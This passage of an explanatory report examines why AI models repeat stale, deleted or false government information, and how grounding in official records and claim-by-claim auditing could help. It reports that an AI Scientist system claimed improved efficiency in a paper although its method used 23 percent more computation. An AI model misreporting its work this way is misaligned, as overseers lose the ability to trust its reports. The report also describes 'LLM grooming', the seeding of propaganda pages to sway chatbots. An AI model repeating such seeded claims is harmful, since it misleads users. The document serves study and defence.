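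The data.gov.uk test in Simperl's lecture also comes from this research. All five correct answers concerned the share of English households with a working smoke alarm. In four of the five cases, the prompt contained figures from earlier years, so the models may have guessed a similar number. Majithia and Simperl conclude that data.gov.uk "is not a data provider for AI", and suggest that crawlers may miss its tables because many are downloadable files. That is plausible but uncertain, because the models also did poorly on the control figures.

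### Old notices beside new ones

Official announcements can become outdated within weeks. In 2026 CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, announced the end of GAMECHANGER, a search tool for defence policy documents. In one version of the notice, users would be able to search policy through GenAI.mil from 26 June. In another version, CDAO promised only beta access on that date and the full service later in the summer. A model with access only to the first version could give the wrong date for the full service and cite an official source for it.

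Withdrawn guidance can survive in unofficial copies. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has rescinded 67 guidance documents under its current leadership, according to Banking Dive. A former employee runs a mirror of the bureau's website as it was before February 2025. The mirror presumably still shows guidance from that time as current. University at Buffalo's *Government Information Data Rescue* lists mirrors of other former government sites, with addresses as close as possible to the originals. These copies are useful to historians, but a crawler may collect them without any sign that the text is obsolete.

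Nobody seems to have counted how many announcements stay online after a government cancels the programme. Counting them would be difficult because governments usually issue a press release when they launch a programme, but its end may appear only as a missing line in a later budget.

Most web pages lack a reliable date. Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10 to 15 percent of the pages in each crawl. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which compares ten corpora, lists when some of them were collected but has no field for when their contents were published. The two dates can be far apart. Dodge and colleagues used the Internet Archive's first copy of each page as a rough guide to its age and found that some pages in C4 were 10 to 20 years old. A model can therefore learn from a 2005 notice and a 2019 notice with only the wording to indicate which is newer.

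### Pages that disappear

Some loss of web pages is ordinary. Pew Research Center tested almost a million addresses that Common Crawl had collected since 2013 (*When Online Content Disappears*, 2024). By October 2023, 38 percent of the pages from 2013 were inaccessible, as were 8 percent of those from 2023. ISSN's summary of the study, also titled *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), reports that 21 percent of government pages in a separate check had at least one broken link. City governments' pages were especially likely to have them. The 21 percent counts government pages with broken links, not government pages that have disappeared.

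Governments have also removed pages deliberately. In early 2025, The New York Times found that more than 8,000 US federal pages had disappeared within days, but it had no comparable figures for earlier administrations. WS-DL's *Establishing a Baseline by Administration for the Takedown of US Government Webpages* (2025) compares administrations for one agency, which deals with substance abuse and mental health. The researchers used the Internet Archive to count the pages and files that disappeared in each new president's first month, leaving out those that had only moved.

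| New administration | Items archived before | Items gone a month later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2009 | 10,781 | 0 | 0% |
| Trump, 2017 | 23,145 | 25 | 0.108% |
| Biden, 2021 | 173,088 | 26 | 0.015% |
| Trump, 2025 | 559,091 | 365 | 0.065% |

The researchers describe the Trump administrations' deletions as 6 to 10 times those of the other two administrations, but their table gives rates about 7 and 4 times Biden's. The numbers are small and come from a single agency, so they are weak evidence about the whole government.

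Environmental pages have changed more. Michigan Public's *Far more environmental data is being deleted in Trump's second term* (2025) reports that EDGI, a monitoring group, recorded 632 important changes to federal websites in the administration's first 100 days, compared with 371 in the same period of 2017. EDGI was watching only 4,429 pages in 2025, down from more than 25,000 in 2017, so the true increase could be larger than the counts suggest, unless the shorter list concentrated on pages that were likely to change. EDGI's later *EPA Scrubs Information About Climate Change Indicators and Impacts* describes a climate home page that was still online although many of its links no longer worked.

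On 19 May 2026, the CFPB removed all newsroom items from before February 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Deletes All Public Statements Issued Before Trump Takeover* (2026) reported. The Guardian counted at least 2,228 deleted posts, according to beSpacific's *Consumer protection agency deletes thousands of pages*, while Americans for Financial Reform's *The Trump Vought CFPB deleted nearly 4000 of public announcements* (2026) gives 3,795 pages. The higher count includes the bureau's blog, which probably explains most of the difference.

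Defence sites have also lost material. Lopez (2025) reports in *Defense Department reassesses archived content* that the Pentagon's leadership ordered staff to remove all content on diversity, equity and inclusion from its public platforms. Pew Research Center's *Several top government X accounts have deleted posts from previous administrations* shows that the Department of War is among the agencies that have deleted old posts on X.

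Web archives hold only some of the government pages that have been removed. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Deletes Thousands of Webpages Amid Agency Remake*, the CFPB links to an archived site that has some of its deleted pages. Lawfare used the Internet Archive to rebuild a set of removed Justice Department pages but could not restore 286 because the archive had never copied them.

A deleted page remains in any corpus that already includes it. A model may therefore describe a real press release from 2014 that no longer appears on any official site. Someone who checks only the live site could mistake the description for a fabrication. A stale link in an AI answer can likewise look invented.

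### Sites that block crawlers

Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers what not to copy. Crawlers can ignore the file, although those of the large AI companies generally respect it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones and 9.1 percent of the misinformation ones barred at least one AI crawler. The share for reputable sites was 23 percent in September 2023.

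Longpre and colleagues found that, among the largest sources, the share of news text from sites that fully barred at least one major AI or archive crawler rose from 3 percent in 2023 to nearly 45 percent in April 2024.

This matters for policy because independent reporters often record the delays, overspending and cancellations that official announcements leave out. Models do not necessarily learn mainly from misinformation as a result, because older copies of the news remain in Common Crawl and some publishers sell their articles to AI companies. Part of the gap between the two groups may also reflect popularity. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that blocking varies with a site's popularity as well as its content.

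### Accounts that drop the conditions

Much of what models read about government comes from people's summaries of official text, which lose details. The headline about the Pentagon's new name left out that the name was only a secondary title. This also happens in research. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European language model, reports that chatbots repeated false narratives from a Russian propaganda network in about a third of responses. It does not mention that the auditors had asked specifically about those narratives, so a reader could think that a third of all answers were affected.

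A summary of a grant scheme can mislead in the same way if it gives the maximum payment without the eligibility rules. We don't know how often this happens in writing about policy. Secondary accounts can also be accurate and useful. In the unlearning experiment, which showed this, models still answered questions about veterans' support without the official pages.

### Machine-written pages

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained about a site called News-USA Today. The site had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts within two months, including a "Sarah Chen" and a "Javier Morales", according to an EFF article on Techdirt. After the EFF contacted the site, the site published another story quoting an invented executive director. The EFF blames AI for a wider wave of such quotations but doesn't prove that a model wrote these, though the effect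 on a model that learns from the pages would be the same either way.

Bestvater and colleagues used AI-detection software to estimate how common machine-written text has become. The software flagged 10 percent of pages in the July 2026 crawl and 35 percent of those dated after ChatGPT's release. These figures include human text that AI has heavily edited, and they do not measure how many pages are false.

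Government pages seem much less affected. The software flagged 0.76 percent of .gov pages in early 2026, or about five out of 669. It also flagged roughly 1 percent of all pages from before ChatGPT existed, so all the .gov flags could be false alarms.

### Deliberate seeding and empty spaces

Some people may publish false pages to influence chatbots. In 2024, a French government agency exposed the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that published over 3.6 million articles that year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network mostly republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project suspect that the network's real audience is AI systems, and call the tactic "LLM grooming".

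NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and reported in March 2025 that 33 percent of their answers repeated the claims. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this interpretation, arguing that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, chose obscure ones, and did not clearly separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

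For the reply, researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each in Britain and in Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Four of the 34 used the site to support the falsehood. All 34 came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream media had not covered, and the three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite these sites because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little.

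The lower rates are good evidence that the 33 percent does not apply to ordinary questions. The case against grooming as an explanation is weaker. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have affected all kinds of prompts, but someone trying to influence chatbots would probably succeed most easily on topics where little else has been written. A data void and deliberate seeding can therefore both contribute to the same false answer. Lawfare treats them as separate causes, and even the reply accepts that people can create voids on purpose. The chatbots in both tests could search the web, so their answers may reflect search results more than training.

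Small government programmes are often data voids. An obscure grant scheme may have one official page and no news coverage, so a single false page could become the main source on it. Some developers now remove propaganda sites from their training data, as TildeOpen's developers did with the Pravda network, but they can only remove sites that somebody has already identified.

### Tracing a claim to its source

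If a developer publishes a model's whole corpus, outsiders can search it for the model's own words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose corpus contains 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning that much text for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. It works in five steps:

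1. Find the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the corpus.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones. The tool multiplies together how common each token in a passage is, and keeps the passages with the lowest results. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how closely they match the question and answer.

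The search takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo wrote that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found the same words in the training data, with the address of the original page.

A match shows that the words were available to the model but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, does not prove that the document caused the answer or that the claim is true. The tool can also miss a source if the model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with altered names and found that it performed poorly on passages longer than 15 tokens. Prose may behave differently, but a paraphrased policy document would cause a similar problem.

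Influence functions try to measure cause instead of shared wording. They estimate how the loss on an answer would change if a training document had counted slightly more:

influence = −∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document).

Here ∇L measures how the loss responds to small changes in each model parameter, and H describes how those responses change for every pair of parameters. A negative result means the document made the answer more likely. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Liu and colleagues call the method intractable for corpora of trillions of tokens, though Majithia and Simperl point to newer approximations that may eventually make it practical.

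Outsiders cannot use either method on models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because the developers do not publish their training corpora. They can search Common Crawl for an invented programme's name, but a match would show only that the name could have been in the training data. The lack of a match would be even weaker evidence, since the model may have learned the name from licensed or private text.

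### Did the model repeat it or invent it?

Without the corpus, investigators must rely on indirect clues. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* uses two. The chatbots' answers contained no made-up web addresses, and several chatbots supported the same false claim when given the same prompt. Both suggest that the chatbots were repeating existing pages. By contrast, the three chatbots that gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation were almost certainly inventing them.

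| Clue | More likely explanation | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An older page has the same name and details | Repetition | The model may never have read the page |
| Several models give the same false detail | Repetition | Models with similar training may make similar guesses |
| The details change each time somebody asks | Invention | A model may also misremember a real page in different ways |
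| No page has the name | Invention | The page may have disappeared before anyone archived it |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Correcting or removing a false page can stop a model with web search from repeating its claims. It would not prevent invented claims, which may come from gaps in the corpus, such as facts that appear only once, rather than from false text.

### Do inventions return in later training?

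A new model could learn about an invented programme if somebody published another model's answer, a crawler copied the page, and a developer used the copy as training data. There is evidence for some of these steps. People publish invented material, including in official reports, and Common Crawl now contains many machine-written pages. Training data contained machine-made text even before chatbots. Dodge and colleagues found that more than 10 percent of the patents in C4 came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English, so machine translation probably produced many of the English versions.

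The last step lacks direct evidence, since none of these studies traces an invented programme from one model's answer into a later model's corpus and then into that model's answers. Developers may filter out some pages that mention invented programmes, and a name that appears on only one page may have little effect on the model. Researchers with an open corpus could test for feedback by looking for invented names that are missing from older crawls, appear in newer ones, and then turn up in the answers of models trained on the newer text.

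Systems with web search can pick up another system's invented claim without any new training. They can find a false page as soon as a search engine lists it and cite it in an answer the same day.

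## What would reliable grounding need?

Reliable grounding would need official records that software can search, and a way to find the text in force on a given date. Dates are a particular problem for policy questions because a genuine official document may describe a process that has since ended. Every claim would also need a link to a supporting passage, and the system would have to report failed searches. Some of this already works. In a US government test, direct access to official data raised a model's accuracy from 18 to 95 percent, and a British chatbot that draws only on official guidance reached 90 percent.

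A system would need six things, in this order:

1. An authoritative record in a form that software can read.
2. The date of each document and a history of its versions.
3. Retrieval that finds the text currently in force.
4. A link from each atomic claim to a specific passage.
5. A check that the cited document exists, followed by a check that the passage supports the claim.
6. An answer that reports "not found" when a search finds nothing.

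The order matters because later steps cannot correct errors made in earlier ones. If retrieval misses the version of a policy currently in force, the checks in the fifth step may confirm an answer taken from an outdated document.

### Giving models direct access to official records

Many official websites load their figures with scripts, which makes the figures hard for AI systems to collect. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues at the US General Services Administration tested how much this matters. In July 2025 they asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini about USAspending, which records federal contracts, grants and loans, and CDC PLACES, which gives local health estimates.

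On questions that asked for a figure, the models got none right for USAspending and about 2 percent right for PLACES. They did much better on questions about how the datasets work, probably because ordinary web pages explain this. When the researchers pasted the correct data into the prompt, ChatGPT interpreted it correctly in nearly every case, so the main obstacle was finding the data.

Many of the wrong answers about PLACES came from confusing the year of a release with the year of its data. The 2024 release contains data from 2022, but the models looked for 2022 data in the 2022 release.

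The team then connected Claude Sonnet 4 to both datasets through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server gives a model a set of tools and describes what each one does. If a user asks how many adults in a county went to the dentist in 2018, the model picks the PLACES tool and fills in the year, measure and place. The server turns these into a database query and returns the result, which the model uses to write its answer.

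With the servers, Claude answered every PLACES question correctly and 17 of the 19 USAspending questions that the tools covered. Of the two it missed, one failed because part of USAspending was offline, and the other was partly correct. The reported 95 percent is the average of the two datasets' scores, and the 18 percent seems to be the same average without the servers.

Much of this improvement came from Claude answering questions it had previously declined. Without the server, it gave no figure for any PLACES question and instead explained how to look the figure up. The rise from 18 to 95 percent therefore shows that the servers made Claude more useful, but not that they removed an equally large number of hallucinations.

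Three further questions needed data that the tools could not reach. On these, the servers sometimes made the answers worse, because Claude used an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong answer where it had previously given none. Three questions are too few to estimate a rate, and newer models may choose tools better. But a model connected to a spending database could make a similar error when asked about an invented programme, by returning the budget of a real one with a similar name. Tests of these connections should therefore include questions about invented programmes.

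Official publishers are starting to offer such connections themselves. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) runs GovInfo, a free online collection of federal laws, regulations and congressional documents. GPO announced an MCP server for GovInfo in December 2025, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap*. The public preview began in January 2026, as Price reported in *Research Tools* (2026). GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* presents the server as a way to give models more up-to-date information without retraining them. GPO also provides a programming interface and bulk files in XML, a format that labels the parts of a document so software can find a particular section.

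Congress.gov and the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and notices, have programming interfaces too. So does legislation.gov.uk, the official site for UK laws, which can show many laws as they stood on an earlier date. Nobody seems to have published a test of how these four services affect the accuracy of policy answers. The services cover laws and formal notices better than internal defence decisions, which the Pentagon often publishes as separate PDF files.

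### Is JCIDS still in use?

At the Army War College in early 2026, ChatGPT described JCIDS, the Pentagon's former process for deciding what capabilities its forces need, as if it were still current. The statement "JCIDS is the US military's process for setting requirements" already makes only one claim, but nobody can check it without a date. An official might, for example, want to know whether it is true in December 2026.

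A search could easily return the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), which introduces JCIDS as "the primary U.S. Department of Defense (DOD) process" for determining weapon requirements. That was correct on 14 November 2024, the date at the top of the document. But retrieval systems usually split documents into short passages, and a passage with this sentence but not the date would seem to support the wrong answer. The file also ends with a timestamp of 24 June 2025, so software that used the latest date in the file would treat the text as seven months newer than it is.

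The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Instructions*, an official list of rules, includes a 2021 charter for implementing JCIDS, with no note that the process has ended. The page's footer is dated 14 February 2025, but the list includes instructions from 28 February and 20 March 2025 and a change from 10 April. The page date is therefore unreliable, and a system needs the date of each entry.

A Pentagon memo, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), changed the process. In it, the department's leaders told the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to start closing JCIDS immediately, and ordered its instructions and manuals withdrawn within 120 days. The armed services would become responsible for their own requirements. The council that had approved those requirements would stop doing so as far as the law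 allowed, and would rank the military's most important shared problems each year.

Retrieval could still favour the older primer because its opening sentence closely matches the question. A better system would look for later documents that amend or cancel the first one it finds. It would also need a clean copy of the text. In text extracted from the memo's PDF, one mention of JCIDS appears as "JCTDS", so a search for the correct name would miss that passage.

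Even the memo's date is uncertain. The official copy is dated 7 November 2025, but Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) describes a memo with the same title from 20 August. The Pentagon may have reissued it. The 120-day deadline would be 18 December 2025 if counted from the August date, or 7 March 2026 if counted from the November one. If the March deadline is right, some JCIDS rules may still have been in force during the War College examinations.

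The memo is good evidence that the Pentagon ordered the end of JCIDS, but not that officials carried out the order. The best evidence that they did is *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* (Bertuca, 2026), which reported on 30 January that the Pentagon had formally put a replacement in place. This is a news report, so a careful checker would also look for the official document that replaced the 2021 charter.

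| Source | Date | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | 14 November 2024 | JCIDS was the main process at that time |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Footer from February 2025, entries up to April | The old charter was still on the official list |
| Breaking Defense | August 2025 | Pentagon leaders had ordered the end of JCIDS |
| Office of the Secretary of War | 7 November 2025 on the official copy | The wording of the order and the 120-day limit |
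| Bertuca | 30 January 2026 | A replacement was in place |

An answer based on these sources could read:

*No. Pentagon leaders ordered the end of JCIDS in 2025, and a news report from 30 January 2026 describes its replacement. The official copy of the order is dated 7 November 2025, although an earlier report dates it to August.*

Each claim in this answer would link to its own passage. The claim about the order would link to the paragraph of the memo that starts the closure, and the claim about the replacement to the news report. A working link to the memo would show only that the memo exists. The second check, whether the passage supports the claim, would catch an answer that cited the memo as proof that the replacement was running.

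If a checker cannot find an official notice withdrawing the JCIDS manual, the answer should state this and name the places searched. A mention of JCIDS in another current directive does not prove that the process is still in effect. The memo instructs officials to remove such references, but some directives may keep the old name until somebody updates them.

### GOV.UK Chat and the remaining tenth

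GOV.UK Chat is an assistant that answers only from guidance on the UK government's website. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. Accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest benchmark to 90 percent, which the team attributes to its data scientists and better underlying models. The latest version uses Anthropic's Claude.

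Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards of published government content. Many of the 10 percent that failed covered only part of the question, so that figure is not a hallucination rate. The share of answers that contained a false statement is probably lower, but the Government Digital Service does not report it separately.

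An accurate answer can still do harm if it is incomplete. For example, a firm may lose a grant if an answer correctly explains that it qualifies but leaves out the deadline. In a policy briefing, a missing exception could matter as much as a wrong figure.

The chatbot answered 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 percent accuracy applies to the answers it gave, about 79 percent of these questions got an accurate answer, 9 percent got a faulty one and 12 percent got none. Models answering from memory in CitizenQuery-UK abstained on less than 1.4 percent of questions about similar subjects. The two tests differ in many ways, but a system that has to stay within official guidance will probably leave more questions unanswered. Some failures came from unclear questions, so the team now lets the chatbot ask users what they mean.

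Errors add up when somebody combines several answers. If each answer has a 90 percent chance of being accurate and the errors are independent, the chance that ten answers are all accurate is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

An official would have to check those ten answers before putting them into a briefing. But the same chatbot could save time if it were used to find the right guidance page, because users can open the page and read it themselves.

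The score is also weak evidence of how well GOV.UK Chat would answer many policy questions. Official guidance explains how to use existing services, but often does not cover how much a programme cost or whether an evaluation found that it worked. Because graders compare answers with published content, they could mark an answer as accurate even if the guidance were out of date. The Government Digital Service tested its own product and gives no figures for its claim that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than popular assistants on government questions.

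Checking every claim against its source before showing an answer would also make answers slower. They already took 10.7 seconds on average, and users in one test were more satisfied when the team simulated faster ones.

### Auditing an answer claim by claim

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, February 2026) proposes how a system could record the evidence for each claim. It argues that AI agents now write reports so easily that checking them is most of the work. Under its proposed definition, a report is auditable only if independent reviewers can check it with far less effort than it took to produce, using just the report, its sources and a record of how the two connect.

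The main example is the AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes research papers. Its goal was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network, but its method used 23 percent more. Its paper still claimed improved efficiency because accuracy had risen. The system's logs recorded which programs it ran, but not why it treated higher accuracy as efficiency. Independent evaluators had to spend hours working through the code and logs to find the problem.

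Rasheed and colleagues propose storing the evidence as a graph, a network of points joined by labelled links. Some points are sources, each with an excerpt and a timestamp. Others are reasoning steps or the claims in the final report. A link records whether one point supports, contradicts or refines another, or has to come before it. Four measures then describe how easy the report is to audit:

provenance coverage = claims with a complete path to their sources / all claims

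provenance soundness = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations

contradiction transparency = conflicts that the report mentions / all conflicts among the sources

audit effort = average time an expert needs to check a claim.

Software decides whether a source supports a claim by giving the pair a score between 0 and 1 and accepting it if the score is above a threshold. The threshold can vary by field. A defence ministry might set a high one for budget figures, which would reject more bad citations but also more good ones.

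In the published example, an agent uses four sources to make three claims about whether retrieval improves accuracy. Only one claim has a complete path, so coverage is 0.33. One of the four citations supports its claim, so soundness is 0.25. The agent's report mentions neither of two conflicts, so transparency is 0. A second version with explicit reasoning steps scores 1 on all three measures. The example illustrates the method but does not test a working system. It also counts conflicts between sources and claims, while the formula counts conflicts between two sources, so the definition needs tightening before anyone could use it to compare systems.

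The JCIDS case shows a bigger gap. Suppose an agent finds only the 2024 primer and reports that JCIDS is the main process. Every claim has a path to a source, and the source supports it, so coverage and soundness are both 1. With only one source there are no conflicts to count, so the answer would get the best possible scores and still be wrong in December 2026.

The graph stores a timestamp for each source, but none of the four measures uses it. For policy work, a fifth measure could give the share of claims that rest on the version of a policy in force on the date in question. Dates would also help to interpret apparent conflicts, such as the one between the primer and the memo, which can both be correct for their own dates.

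Rasheed and colleagues also answer four likely objections. One is that larger models will solve the problem. They reply that readers need to know which source supports which claim even if the model is right. This is convincing for government work, where officials often have to show their evidence. Another objection is that ordinary activity logs are enough, but the AI Scientist's logs did not show why it made its mistake.

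Their replies on cost and delay are less certain. They argue that graphs can reduce costs and that a short wait for checks avoids much longer corrections later. That may be true for a report that takes an agent hours to write, but a chatbot that answers in ten seconds has less time for checking. Nobody has measured how much time these graphs would save a policy official.

### Rules for human analysts

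US intelligence analysts already follow detailed rules about sources. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires them to cite the sources of important information and describe anything that affects a source's quality or credibility. Directive 203, which sets wider standards, requires them to separate what their sources reported from their own assumptions and judgements, and to explain how uncertain those judgements are.

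A model with retrieval could meet the citation rule if the software kept the link between each claim and its source passage. It could also report a source's publisher and date. Judging credibility is harder. In the JCIDS case, a model would have to recognise that the primer is too old, despite its reliable publisher, and that the official memo does not prove the change took place.

A model may have difficulty separating reporting from judgement, because it can answer from memory and attach a source afterwards. A label such as "from the memo" is reliable only if the software around the model controls when it appears. One solution is to let the model mark a claim as sourced only when a separate check finds support for it in a retrieved passage, and to mark everything else as the model's own inference.

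Directive 203 also defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent. A model's use of these words is informative only if its claims turn out to be true about as often as the words indicate. Testing this would require a large set of policy claims already known to be true or false. The directive also bars analysts from giving a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, since readers may confuse how probable an event is with how good the evidence is.

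Agencies have to review samples of their finished reports against these standards. A ministry could do the same with a chatbot's answers. The sample should include answers to questions about obscure and invented programmes, because ordinary questions would rarely reveal the errors described here.

### Wording an uncertain answer

Developers ask for similar care in their published rules. In its constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to acknowledge uncertainty and to avoid expressing more or less confidence than they have. In May 2024, OpenAI's first Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, hedging makes a right answer worse and a wrong answer better, so a model should hedge only when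 it is unsure. These rules describe the developers' aims but are not evidence of how well the models meet them.

Heavy hedging makes an answer less useful because readers can't tell which parts need checking. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, one of them unsupported, and each takes five minutes to check. If the model marks only the unsupported claim, the reader can check it in five minutes, but if the model adds "may" or "possibly" to all ten, the reader has to check for 50 minutes or guess which claim is unsupported.

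A useful answer would therefore explain why a particular claim is uncertain. The examples below use the JCIDS memo and the made-up Harbour Readiness Skills Programme.

| Situation | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| A source states the claim | The memo dated 7 November 2025 orders the end of JCIDS. |
| The model has inferred it | The memo allows 120 days, so the deadline was probably 7 March 2026. |
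| Sources disagree | The official copy is dated 7 November, but a news report gives 20 August. |
| The search found nothing | A search of the ministry's announcements and annual reports found no Harbour Readiness Skills Programme. Small schemes may not appear there. |
| The public cannot check | The programme may be classified, so public records cannot confirm it or rule it out. |

A "not found" answer is much more useful if it states which records were searched and when. A reader can then judge how complete those records are and decide whether to look elsewhere. If a database was offline, as part of USAspending was during the test, the answer should report that the connection failed rather than that the programme was not found.

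The software that runs a model's searches can record where it looked and what came back. Training the model to decline more often would not provide this information, because a model can learn to write "I don't know" without having searched anything.

### Secret programmes, faulty records and the cost of checking

Grounding in public records cannot settle claims about classified programmes. Some unclassified information is also missing from these records or added late. USAspending holds back defence spending data for 90 days and omits some of it, so a model connected to the database might wrongly conclude that a contract signed last month does not exist. The server could reduce this risk by returning a warning about the delay whenever a search for a defence contract finds nothing.

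Records can also be wrong. For example, in *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data*, the announcement of the test of direct data access, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) describe an improvement in accuracy "by 95%". Their full report gives a rise from 18 to 95 percent, which is 77 percentage points. A model that repeated the announcement's figure would be citing a real official page that supports its claim, but the figure would still be misleading. Comparing the page with the full report would reveal the mistake.

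Sometimes no better document is available to check a source against. The West Midlands Police report on Maccabi Tel Aviv was an official record, and an answer grounded in it would have repeated its reference to a football match that never took place. Important claims therefore need at least one more source that is independent of the first. Three news articles that rely on the same press release count as one source.

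Human checking is the most time-consuming part, so a link to a paragraph is much more useful than a link to a 200-page document. As an illustration, if a briefing contains 40 claims and a person needs five minutes to find and read the evidence for each, checking takes more than three hours. If each claim links directly to a passage and takes one minute to check, the work takes 40 minutes.

Software can do some of the checking, as urlhealth did by removing most broken links. But automated tools that check whether a page supports a claim make mistakes, so people would need to review the claims with the most serious consequences. If a claim is about an unfamiliar programme, they should first check that the programme exists.
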